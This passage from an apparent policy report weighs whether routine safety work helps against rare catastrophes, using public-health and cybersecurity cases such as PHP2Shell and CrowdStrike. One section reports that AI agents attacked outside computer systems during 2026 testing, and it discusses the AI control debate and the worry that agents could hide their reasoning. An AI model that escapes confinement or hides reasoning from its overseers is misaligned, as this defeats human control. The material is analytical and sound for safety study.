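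They did find that delays in approving or importing the vaccine, which occurred in many countries, may explain the difference in speed. Often, officials had never dealt with influenza vaccine or had no procedure for emergency approvals. Among countries with records on this, 6 of 21 with a seasonal program had such a delay, compared with 41 of 63 without one. Officials who clear influenza vaccine shipments every year already know most of what a pandemic shipment requires.

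### Wealth and competence as rival explanations

Richer countries are more likely to have seasonal programs, and they might also fill in WHO's forms faster for other reasons. About 3% of the low-income countries had a program, against 34% of the lower-middle-income countries and half of the richer ones. When Porter and colleagues adjusted for income group and for WHO's initial order of priority, the hazard ratio for submitting a plan fell only from 2.1 to 1.9. Wealth therefore probably doesn't explain most of the result, though the three income groups are broad, and countries in the same group can differ widely in wealth.

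General competence is harder to rule out. A well-run health ministry might both start an influenza program and respond quickly to a pandemic, even if neither caused the other. Countries with a national influenza laboratory also submitted plans faster (hazard ratio 2.3), as did countries that monitored vaccine side effects (1.8). The researchers tested each feature separately, so the results don't show which ones mattered.

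Having a program for the Hib vaccine, which protects children against a type of bacterial meningitis, did not predict a faster response. This seems to be evidence that general competence is not the whole explanation, but the analysis was preliminary and used limited data. Donors also help poor countries buy many childhood vaccines, while Gavi, the main international vaccine fund, does not support influenza vaccine. A Hib program may therefore be a weaker sign of a capable ministry than an influenza program that the country had to pay for itself.

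COVID-19 provided a second test with a different disease. *Health Worker Influenza Vaccination Programs* (McCarron, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 low- and middle-income countries, 24 of which had been vaccinating health workers against influenza for at least two years before 2019. A year after COVID-19 vaccination began, estimated coverage of the general population was 46% in those 24 countries and 25% in the other 36.

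But the two groups of countries differed greatly in income and region. Median income per person was $4,555 in the countries with a program and $1,390 in those without. None of the 24 countries with a program was low-income or in WHO's African region, while 24 of the 36 without one were in that region. Richer countries could also buy scarce COVID-19 vaccine sooner. McCarron and colleagues report that the association persisted when they accounted for national income, and that it was strong among the poorer countries alone, at 52% against 22%. They found no significant difference among upper-middle-income countries, but only three of those lacked a program, so a real difference would have been hard to detect.

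Their interviews in 16 of the countries give mixed support to the idea that influenza programs supplied the necessary tools. Only 5% of senior clinic staff in countries with a program reported too little refrigeration for COVID-19 vaccines, compared with 24% elsewhere. Contrary to what the idea predicts, staff in countries without a mature program were more likely to say they had reused influenza tools (49%, compared with 19% in countries with one).

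Seasonal influenza vaccination programs probably speed up the response to a pandemic, though by an uncertain amount. Many of the researchers on both studies worked for WHO or the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which promote influenza vaccination, but they published enough detail for readers to see the weaknesses. Influenza is also an easy case for transfer, because pandemic vaccine needs the same refrigerators, import permits and clinics as seasonal vaccine, whereas a filter for scam messages and a filter for dangerous biology have much less in common. Neither study measured what else a country could have done with the money it spent on seasonal influenza, so a program could have improved the pandemic response while crowding out another defense.

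### Nigeria's polio program and Ebola

Nigeria used staff and tools from its routine polio work against Ebola, a very different disease. The country had 122 cases of wild polio in 2012, and that October it opened a national emergency center to run its eradication campaign, according to *The role of polio emergency operations centers*. On July 20, 2014, a man with Ebola flew from Liberia to Lagos and collapsed at the airport. Doctors diagnosed him three days later, and that day senior staff from the polio center went to Lagos to open an Ebola center on the same model.

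*The Role of the Polio Program Infrastructure in Response to Ebola* (Vaz, Mkanda and colleagues, 2016) describes what Nigeria's polio program contributed to the country's Ebola response. The program's deputy manager ran the response. Officers who had spent years searching communities for paralyzed children searched for people who had been in contact with an Ebola patient. They reported from the field by mobile phone, as the program had learned to do while tracking vaccination teams in northern Nigeria. The tact they had needed to get laboratory samples in difficult cases of paralysis also helped them persuade reluctant Ebola contacts to cooperate. They followed 892 contacts and lost track of only one. Nigeria had 20 confirmed or probable cases and eight deaths, and WHO declared the outbreak over after 93 days.

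Most of these researchers worked for WHO, which helps run the polio program, and they could not compare Nigeria's response with what would have happened without the program. It also helped that doctors identified the first patient quickly and that oil companies lent vehicles. Vaz and colleagues say that the cost of the response would make it hard to repeat in places without ready money. Still, the same managers, field officers and phone methods moved directly from polio to Ebola, so the polio program almost certainly built a defense against Ebola. It is much less clear how large the outbreak would have been without it.

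The same program also took workers from other services. *A qualitative exploration of the contributions of Polio Eradication Initiative* (Akinyemi, Adebayo and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 29 people who had worked on polio in Nigeria. Several credited the program with stopping Ebola and improving measles campaigns. But they also said that health workers left their normal duties during polio campaigns, largely because the campaigns paid extra. One said that a rural clinic may have a single qualified worker, who delivers babies, gives routine vaccines and also has to run the polio campaign.

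These criticisms are fairly credible because they come from people with a stake in the program's reputation. But only three of the 29 interviewees were frontline workers, and interviews can't measure how many children missed a vaccine or how many mothers went without care. Other evidence suggests the program also helped routine services. *Contribution of Global Polio Eradication Initiative–Funded Personnel* reports that surveyed polio-funded staff in Nigeria spent about 37% of their time on polio and 53% on other immunization and child health work. In Afghanistan, the shares were 74% and 23%. Both accounts of Nigeria can be true, because the survey covered staff the polio program paid, while the complaints concerned clinic workers it borrowed.

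In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the phones and the experience made *g* negative, and the single worker in a rural clinic made it positive. Only the help against Ebola is evidence of how routine work affects defenses against rare catastrophes. The loss of clinic workers is closer to evidence of the reverse effect, since an urgent campaign displaced everyday care. The polio program also had generous donors and a presidential task force, which is unusual for routine work, so a poorly funded program might have had little to offer the Ebola response in 2014.

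### Routine care during a meningitis campaign in Mali

In December 2010, three regions of Mali spent ten days vaccinating people aged 1 to 29 against meningitis A. Mounier-Jack, Burchett and colleagues (2014), in *Meningococcal vaccine introduction in Mali through mass campaigns*, measured displacement instead of only asking about it, by comparing clinic records from those days with the same dates in the months before and after. Their results are evidence on the reverse question, whether defending against a rarer threat crowds out routine work, though meningitis epidemics are far more common than the catastrophes at issue for AI.

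| Average per working day | November 14–23 | Campaign, December 14–23 | January 14–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children receiving routine vaccines, 15 facilities | 45 | 13 | 50 |
| Antenatal visits, 18 facilities | 63 | 56 | 66 |

During the campaign, routine vaccinations fell by 71 to 74% and antenatal visits by 10 to 15%. Twelve of 18 facilities stopped routine vaccination altogether. Vaccinations were 79% lower than in the days just before the campaign and 87% lower than in the days just after, but those figures exaggerate the effect because clinics saw fewer children in the middle of every month.

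Some of the children who missed vaccinations during the campaign were probably vaccinated later. In the last days of December, facilities vaccinated 99 children a day, compared with 70 and 81 at the end of the adjacent months. If the extra children were those the campaign had displaced, roughly half of the missed vaccinations took place by the end of the year, and the lasting harm of one campaign was smaller than it appears from the daily figures. But Mali held 28 health campaigns in two years, lasting 134 days in total, and some officials worried that repeated interruptions would make the public lose trust in clinics.

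Many regional and national officials told the researchers that routine vaccination had continued during the campaign, but the clinics' records showed otherwise. An AI company's managers could be just as wrong about whether a new project has displaced other safety work, and without records nobody would find out.

The campaign brought some benefits. Officials said its training refreshed general vaccination skills, although staff at 15 of the 18 facilities said it had focused mainly on the new vaccine. The government had also improved refrigeration beforehand. One facility kept up its usual vaccinations because the charity Médecins Sans Frontières carried out the campaign there with its own staff. Bringing in separate workers can prevent a campaign from displacing routine vaccination, but elsewhere in the district some clinic staff still had to leave their posts to supervise.

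### Bioterrorism money and the smallpox campaign

The United States offers evidence of the reverse, on a much larger scale. In the fall of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores that killed five people. In June 2002, Congress authorized almost $1.6 billion to prepare for bioterrorism and other health emergencies. For *Progress and Peril*, Gursky (2003) interviewed eight state and 34 local health officials about how they were using the money.

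The effects of such grants depend largely on the conditions the government attaches. *Categorical grants* pay for a single purpose, such as tuberculosis control, while *block grants* let a state spend the money on the health problems it considers most important. Gursky explains that categorical grants attract loyal supporters who defend them in Congress, but that they create separate "silos" because agencies can't easily combine them. Block grants are more flexible but easier to cut, because no particular group depends on them. AI companies face a similar choice in deciding whether to give catastrophic risks a separate budget or fund all safety work together.

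*Emergency Preparedness, Bioterrorism, and the States* (Markowitz and Rosner, 2004) draws on interviews with state officials about the first two years after September 11. The officials reported better laboratories, more capacity to investigate outbreaks, more secure communications and closer work with the police, all of which could also help with ordinary disease. But some health administrators feared within weeks that the focus on bioterrorism would distort their priorities, and other officials worried about services unrelated to terrorism. The general rebuilding of public health that many had hoped for in 2001 risked stalling.

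Late in 2002, the federal government also told states to vaccinate health workers against smallpox, a disease that vaccination had eradicated decades earlier, so that protected staff would be ready if terrorists released the virus. The campaign gave states a group of vaccinated workers who could respond to an outbreak, but it added to the strain on state budgets. These were already shrinking because of a recession that had begun in some states before September 11. Cuts to routine services in these years are therefore weak evidence of displacement unless an official can link a particular cut to the new duties.

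The harshest critics thought the effort did more harm than good. In *The pitfalls of bioterrorism preparedness*, Cohen, Gould and Sidel (2004) blamed the smallpox program for several deaths and many serious illnesses, and argued that there was never clear evidence of a smallpox threat. They also linked the anthrax in the letters to secret US military laboratories and warned that expanding the kind of research done there would make another release more likely. If they were right about the anthrax, work meant to defend against a catastrophe helped cause an attack.

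The absence of a smallpox attack doesn't prove that the preparation was a waste, just as a year without a fire doesn't prove that insurance was. The critics' better argument is that the vaccine's harms were certain while the threat was speculative. Whether the program was worthwhile therefore depends on how likely an attack was in 2003, which nobody could measure. The critics' argument applies less to laboratories and disease surveillance, which are useful even without an attack.

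In *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19*, Sharfstein and Lurie (2023) reject the charge that preparedness funding directly harmed other public health work, and they credit it with making many health departments respond much faster to emergencies. But they also describe departments where the preparedness program had a closet full of expensive new computers while other divisions lost funding every year. Lurie once led the federal preparedness office, so she is hardly neutral, but the two are frank about its failures. Their account suggests that bioterrorism money mostly coincided with cuts to routine work rather than causing them.

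### The all-hazards approach

Governments have tried to defend against frequent and rare threats with the same spending. Under an *all-hazards approach*, an agency builds general abilities, such as detecting outbreaks, moving supplies and informing the public, instead of a separate system for each threat. Congress adopted this idea in the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006, after SARS and avian influenza had shown that natural outbreaks could be as dangerous as terrorist attacks. The law covered both natural and deliberate threats and created an agency to develop vaccines and drugs against them.

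Congress broadened the mission but did not provide steady money for everyday public health. After the 2008 financial crisis, state and local governments cut tens of thousands of public health jobs. Preparedness staff kept writing plans and holding drills, but as Sharfstein and Lurie explain, those plans assumed an ordinary public health system that no longer worked well in many places.

Earlier research on SARS and influenza vaccines helped scientists design COVID-19 vaccines quickly, and the government used powers dating from the 2006 law to pay for several candidates at once. The pandemic response was much worse where it depended on routine capacity. The CDC's first diagnostic test failed, old laboratory computer systems delayed reports, and health departments lacked the staff to trace contacts.

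The Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first in the world for preparedness, with a score of 83.5 out of 100, four months before the pandemic reached the country in force. President Trump cited the ranking at a press conference in February 2020. More than a million Americans then died of COVID-19. This case resembles false reassurance, although the misleading evidence was a preparedness score rather than a good record on frequent harms.

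The pandemic is good evidence that emergency plans fail without routine capacity, and therefore that routine work can build defenses against catastrophe. It is weaker evidence against the all-hazards approach, because the United States adopted the name and broad mission but never paid for the everyday capacity it requires. Political division and low trust in government also contributed to deaths, and a better-funded health department could have fixed only part of those problems. The successful vaccines came from research on particular dangers, and general capacity would not have replaced that research.

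### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists often order custom DNA from companies. Before shipping, a company can compare the order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This *synthesis screening* is a second barrier for anyone who gets past an AI company's safeguards against biological misuse.

Screening of synthetic DNA orders was voluntary in the United States until the government issued a new policy on November 5, 2026. Researchers with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that check both orders and customers. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

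Screening targets the worst agents from the start, so it is only indirect evidence on whether work on frequent harms builds defenses against rare catastrophes. Ordinary business practice probably helps more with screening customers than with screening sequences. A company that confirms its customers' identities to prevent payment fraud has already done part of the customer check, but recognizing a dangerous sequence takes biological expertise and an up-to-date list, which fraud prevention doesn't provide.

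The two checks also miss different things. Comparing sequences works best for dangers already listed. Checking customers can raise suspicion about an order for something new, but does little against a qualified scientist at a respected laboratory. AI makes the limits of sequence comparison worse. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* warns that people could use biological design tools to evade screening, and describes a Google DeepMind prototype that puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. Such a mark could help a supplier trace a suspicious design, but only if the designer used a tool that adds it.

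The new policy also has wider gaps. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told *Science* that some of its key terms are vague and that it covers only researchers with federal money. He hopes suppliers will screen all their customers anyway. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it doesn't cover the many benchtop DNA synthesizers already in use, and that people can alter a pathogen without ordering synthetic DNA. Congress could extend the rules to private buyers, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says the text for such a law already exists. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) says foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to sell to American customers.

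Complete coverage matters because someone trying to buy a dangerous sequence needs only one careless supplier. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applies only to suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order. That would stop most people who chose a supplier at random, but not someone who knew which suppliers were careless. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want outsiders to be unable to tell from public information which suppliers would fail.

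Screening may also take time from routine safety work, in which case a defense against rare catastrophes would be crowding out work on frequent harms. Esvelt expects the policy to create a lot of work for institutions' biosafety officers, who also have to prevent ordinary laboratory accidents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has to put the rules into practice quickly, and Endy said it was unclear whether the agency would get the money to do so. Gronvall supports screening but wants more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness, which would help in any pandemic, whether it began in nature or in a laboratory.

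## Case histories from cybersecurity

A computer security team faces attackers every day, whereas a laboratory's biosafety officer may never face a deliberate attack. A few of the team's attackers are very capable, and the same people and tools often have to stop both these and the less capable ones. Most of the evidence from cybersecurity therefore concerns the main question of how routine defense affects protection against severe events.

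### What basic controls do against common attacks

Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that certifies organizations with five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on who can log in to what, protection against malicious software, and prompt updates. The five don't include backups, which help a victim recover from an attack rather than prevent it. Recovery matters most after a severe attack. The scheme began in 2014 and certified 31,294 organizations in the year to February 2024.

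In 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) hired a consultancy to find out how well the scheme works. For the *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), the consultants surveyed 606 organizations that held a certificate or had let one lapse, and 516 that had never had one. They asked about attitudes and precautions rather than trying to measure how many attacks the controls had prevented, because many organizations have never suffered an attack and others are reluctant to admit it. They relied on earlier work for evidence of effectiveness. A 2015 study by Such and colleagues found that the controls mitigated 99% of the internet-based weaknesses it examined. In 2022, certified organizations made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. When the evaluation came out, the UK government said in a speech that the difference was 92%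 in newer data.

Careful organizations may be more likely to get certified and less likely to suffer an attack, whether or not certification protects them. Suppose certification has no effect, and careful firms have a 1% chance of making a claim each year while careless firms have a 10% chance. If 95% of certified firms are careful but only 30% of uncertified firms are, certified firms will claim at a rate of 1.45% and uncertified firms at 7.3%, so the certified firms' rate will be 80% lower.

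Careful firms probably don't sort themselves this neatly, and the 2015 study gives a separate reason to think the controls work. The controls probably prevent many common attacks, but the true effect could be well below 80%. The scheme's users thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls even without a certificate.

Selection matters less when an organization has little choice about certifying. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps run the scheme, describes a large wealth management company that asked more than 2,800 partner businesses to get the stricter certificate, Cyber Essentials Plus, for which an outside assessor tests the controls. Security incidents then fell by around 80%. The partners certified at the company's request, so the group was not limited to careful firms that volunteered. But there was no comparison group, and the NCSC presumably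 chose a success story. In DSIT's survey, about 35% of certified organizations said they had first certified mainly because a government contract required it. Researchers could run a better test by comparing those organizations' insurance claims before and after they certified with the claims of similar firms that never bid for such contracts.

### Whether the same controls limit severe attacks

DSIT says the scheme does not address more advanced, targeted attacks. One reason is that keeping most computers up to date gives excellent protection against an attacker who tries one at random but, by itself, almost none against an attacker who checks them all. If a company keeps 990 of its 1,000 computers up to date, a criminal who tries one and then moves on to another company will fail 99% of the time, but a determined team that checks all 1,000 will find the ten weak ones.

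But capable attackers also use simple methods. The FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), an advisory issued with nine other agencies, describes a campaign to steal data from organizations around the world, including parts of US critical infrastructure. It lists eight software flaws, dating from 2014 to 2023. The agencies' basic advice is to install updates, turn off unused services and require a second proof of identity at login. Attackers with government support were evidently still finding computers that had not been updated for years.

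This is good evidence that basic controls would close some of the routes that severe attackers use. It doesn't show that the attackers would have given up, since a well-funded team that finds an old flaw fixed can look for a new one. But finding a new flaw takes more time and skill, so the team can attack fewer targets. Routine controls therefore build some defense against severe attacks, but much less than the insurance figures suggest.

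Certification might also make managers complacent. In DSIT's survey, 91% of certified organizations said the scheme had made them more confident of their protection. Yet they rated their worry about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among organizations that had never certified, and 76% said they had taken precautions beyond the five controls. Falsely reassured managers would be unlikely to worry more and take extra precautions. But the comparison has the same weakness as the insurance figures, because worried managers may be more likely to seek certificates.

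### The CrowdStrike outage

Security software can itself cause a disaster. The American company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack, and regularly sends it new information about attackers' techniques. On July 19, 2024, one of these routine updates crashed millions of Windows computers worldwide (The Hacker News, 2024). Microsoft estimated the number at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The crash disrupted businesses, travel and hospital care, according to Urgent Communications' *CrowdStrike blames crash on buggy security-content update*.

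CrowdStrike made a small mistake when it gave Falcon a new way to detect attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. According to Sologic, a company that teaches accident analysis, the feature's definition had 21 input fields, but the code that used it supplied only 20 values. This did no harm until an update used the twenty-first field. Falcon then tried to read a value that wasn't there and crashed, and because it runs deep inside Windows, the whole computer crashed with it. CrowdStrike's checking software had also been written on the assumption that there would be 21 values, so it approved the update.

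About 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were online again by July 29, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* notes that machines running Linux or macOS were unaffected because they didn't use the faulty file. An organization with a mix of systems could therefore keep some of its computers working.

So few machines could do so much damage because many important organizations had chosen the same product. Suppose 100 hospitals use 100 different security products, each with a 1% chance a year of a failure that shuts down the hospital's computers. On average, one hospital a year loses its computers, and its neighbors can take its patients. Then all 100 switch to a better product with only a 0.5% chance. The average drops to one hospital every two years, but now all 100 fail together, about once in 200 years, and no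 neighbor can take their patients. Each hospital made a sensible decision, and none could see the danger in its own safety record.

Businesses that build products on the same AI model similarly share its refusal training and often its filters, so a universal jailbreak that works on one product may work on all of them, and a faulty update to a shared filter could stop them all at once. As with the levee effect, good everyday protection encourages people to depend on it more. But outages like CrowdStrike's differ from the AI catastrophes at issue, because nobody was attacking and engineers knew how to undo the damage.

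CrowdStrike now sends such updates to customers in stages, so that a faulty one should crash fewer machines before somebody notices. Staging takes time, and defenders have less of it now that AI finds software flaws so quickly. In November 2026, the US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the National Security Agency to hurried patching of such flaws, the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*.

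### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A month earlier, website operators had faced the opposite danger, patching too slowly. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, released fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run commands on a server without logging in.

An audit had found one of the flaws in 2024. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports several reasons the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language, gave for why it went unfixed. Nobody knew how an attacker could exploit it. Each possible fix might break other software, and the security team, which worked by consensus, couldn't agree on one. The few developers who understood that part of PHP well enough were busy with other work, so progress stopped and started for months. Like the near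 misses that AI incident-reporting laws mostly leave out, the flaw had hurt nobody, so nothing forced the team to decide.

This comes close to a documented case of crowding out. A small group of specialists had too much to do, and a problem that turned out to be severe had to wait. But the foundation didn't say how much of their other work was on minor security reports, and indecision may have delayed the fix as much as lack of time did. The team was clearly under pressure. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), published a week before the release, explains that a small group of volunteers and contractors handles the reports. A person reads each one and tries to reproduce the problem before giving a verdict.

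The security firm Calif changed the assessment in 2026, when it used AI to audit PHP under an OpenAI program that helps secure widely used software and produced working attacks. PHP's developers then followed *coordinated disclosure*, the ordinary practice of keeping a flaw secret until a fix is ready. For months they worked privately with the largest web hosting companies so the companies could protect their servers before the public announcement.

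Secrecy failed shortly before the embargo was due to end. A forum user who didn't know about the embargo accidentally revealed the news, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Chainguard, a company that supplies secure versions of open-source software, shipped the fixes early. Its chief executive said reports of attacks justified this, but Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that the reports are unreliable. PHP's developers brought their release forward by a day.

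Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on October 17, four days before the fixes came out (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). The attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves, in which case no amount of secrecy would have stopped them.

Many operators spent October 21 working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had been installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Meanwhile, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Keeping a list of one's own software is dull, routine work, but an organization with an up-to-date list could have learned within minutes whether it ran PHP.

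The harm reported so far is small compared with what many had feared. By October 29, the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful uses of the flaws, according to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026). Another firm, Dream, described 24 breached firewalls, most of them attacked on October 23 and 24. On 22 of them, the attackers only left themselves a way to return. They went further with the other two, which appeared to belong to an organization affiliated with the US government, and Dream thought the attackers probably still had access to the organization's internal network. Dream suspected a Chinese group. These details come only from Dream, and the US cybersecurity agency declined to comment on them. The firewalls were made by Palo Alto Networks, according to *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell* (Jones, 2026).

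Those attacks came at least two days after PHP's developers had published the fixes. The owner of a firewall that contains PHP usually can't install such fixes directly and has to wait for the manufacturer to adapt and release them. Coordinated disclosure protected the customers of large hosting companies well, but did less for owners of devices that contained PHP.

Developers also had to keep repairing PHP. On November 19, they fixed seven more critical flaws, including one that the October release had only partly fixed, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). Within days, another flaw had reopened the same line of attack, according to *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026).

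By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the alarm had been an emergency or mass hysteria. A quiet month can't settle that, because effective patching and an exaggerated threat would both produce one. The breached firewalls suggest that the threat was real for anyone who had not yet patched. In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, Whittaker (2026), a security journalist who had expected a wave of hacks, credits the disclosure process but also luck, since the flaws were difficult to exploit. If they had been easy to exploit, a disaster might have happened in the day that operators spent looking for PHP on their own servers.

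On balance, the case supports the view that routine work builds defenses against severe events. In October 2026, the industry already had ways to contact hosting companies and distribute fixes, because people in it do both all the time. The case also shows how weak that defense can be when hardly anyone funds it. Whittaker notes that the foundation is receiving more bug reports but has about the same number of contributors.

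### Weaknesses that no patch could fix

Coordinated disclosure works best when somebody can repair the flaw. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced a different kind of flaw. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, the mathematical methods that keep messages secret and prove who sent them. According to the companies' joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the faults lie in the mathematics itself. An engineer can correct a program that misuses a sound method, but everyone who uses a weak method has to switch to another.

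The companies handled the discovery as a researcher would handle an ordinary software flaw. They promptly told the US government, restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods, and agreed with officials on what to disclose and when. On December 2, the government urged organizations to move to other cryptographic methods faster, without fully explaining the discovery. Eight large technology companies backed the call the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

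The replacement already existed because people had prepared for a different rare event. Mathematicians showed in the 1990s that a large enough quantum computer could break much of the cryptography in common use. In 2016, although nobody had built such a machine, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for proposals for *post-quantum cryptography*, methods designed to withstand one. It published the first finished standards in 2024. They use different mathematics, and Anthropic and OpenAI say the new weaknesses don't affect them.

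Confidential disclosure gave defenders a head start over attackers who didn't know about the weaknesses, but it could not have repaired anything. The standards gave defenders a way to fix the weaknesses during that time. If NIST had begun only in December 2026 and taken as long as it did before, it would have finished in about 2034, and the weaknesses would have had to stay secret until then. AI might shorten the work considerably, but it would also help other people rediscover the weaknesses.

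Disclosure is the part of this case that shows routine practice building a defense against a catastrophe. The standards are evidence that some defenses won't exist unless people prepare for a rare event years ahead. No amount of ordinary patching would have produced them, but there is no sign that patching delayed them either, although organizations had not hurried to adopt them. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several more years, and now plan to finish adopting them in the first half of 2027.

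Luck also played a part in making NIST's preparations for quantum computers useful against AI, since the weaknesses happened to be in the older mathematics. Discovering a weakness in the newer mathematics would have been much worse for organizations that had already switched to it. NIST has partly guarded against this by approving backup methods built on other mathematical ideas, which avoids the kind of dependence that made the CrowdStrike failure so damaging.

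The switch also can't protect encrypted messages that someone recorded years ago. That person may be able to read them once the weaknesses become known, whatever encryption the owners use today. A defense that was ready in 2024 therefore came rather late for secrets that have to last for decades.

### Missing precautions or misaligned agents

In 2026, AI agents attacked outside computer systems while being tested. Security practitioners mostly blamed the companies for neglecting basic precautions, while many AI safety researchers saw a failure of alignment, meaning that the agents were pursuing goals their developers did not intend. If the practitioners are right, much of the defense against loss of control is ordinary security work that companies already know how to do.

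Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, take a position between the two. They agree with the practitioners that OpenAI's protections were inadequate, and say that known methods would have prevented the most prominent incident. But they reject the idea that companies only need to apply security methods from thirty years ago. A field called *AI control* aims to limit what an agent can do, whatever its goals. Kapoor and Narayanan consider this an unsolved problem, and think companies will be able to control more capable agents only if they invest enough in it.

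They also agree with the safety researchers that the matter is urgent, but they would put additional funding into control rather than alignment. They want new research, but they also want people to turn known techniques into usable tools and companies to change how they work so that employees adopt those tools. They think AI companies should be liable for what their agents do.

The incidents can't settle which side is right. If proper confinement would have prevented the damage and proper alignment would have prevented the attempt, the lack of either can be blamed. Confinement has the advantage of limiting an agent whether it has bad goals, has misunderstood its task, or is following a criminal's instructions. But safety researchers worry that more capable agents may learn to hide their reasoning and find gaps nobody thought to close. Kapoor and Narayanan are only "cautiously optimistic"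 that control can keep up.

Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that, in their earlier work, they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. OpenAI could afford them, so the obstacle was probably not a shortage of money or knowledge. Kapoor and Narayanan want standards for how AI companies are run, partly to slow down firms that still "move fast and break things." Under such a standard, a manager might have to confirm that a test environment is secure before anyone starts the agents, just as a pilot completes a checklist before takeoff.

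## Surveys of public and expert attention to both kinds of risk

If OpenAI had the money and knowledge to contain its agents, it may have lacked attention to the problem. Surveys can show how the public and outside experts divide their attention between frequent harms and rare catastrophes. Most of them address the reverse of this report's question, because researchers have mainly asked whether talk of catastrophe makes people care less about present harms.

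### Worry and attention during COVID-19

The *finite pool of worry* hypothesis holds that people can worry only so much, so growing more worried about one danger makes them less worried about others. The psychologist Elke Weber proposed it in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. Studies of the 2008 recession seemed to support it, since doubts about climate change grew during the downturn. If the hypothesis holds for AI, a year of news about chatbot scams would leave people less worried about engineered pathogens. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* explains a rival idea, *affect generalization*, which predicts that worry about one danger spreads to others.

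The pandemic allowed researchers to test the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, because it gave almost everyone a large new worry at once. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was just as serious as before. On the fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family," the average rating fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. In June 2020, 55% considered climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, against 33% for COVID-19. But the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in its first six months.

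Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about it did not. Worry might have persisted because people saw the two dangers as related, but this did not fully explain the result. An earlier poster by Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2020), *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, reported the same pattern for terrorism, which has little to do with a virus. However, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites research in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts.

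Limited attention is enough to cause crowding out. An executive can be as worried about pathogens as ever and still spend the whole week on scams. The pandemic studies also come closer to this report's main question than most survey evidence, because a problem that was in the news every day displaced a slower one. The comparison is loose, though, because COVID-19 was itself a catastrophe and AI scams have not taken over daily life in the same way.

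### Five headlines and 10,800 participants

The most direct test for AI is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024, each with different participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Participants in three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read only about AI as a threat to human existence, another only about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third only about benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the answers.

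Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits in up to three ways: whether AI could cause them, how likely they were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings. Its last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and without the adjustment, 69 tests of effects that don't exist would produce three or four false positives on average at the usual 5% threshold.

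| Rating | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
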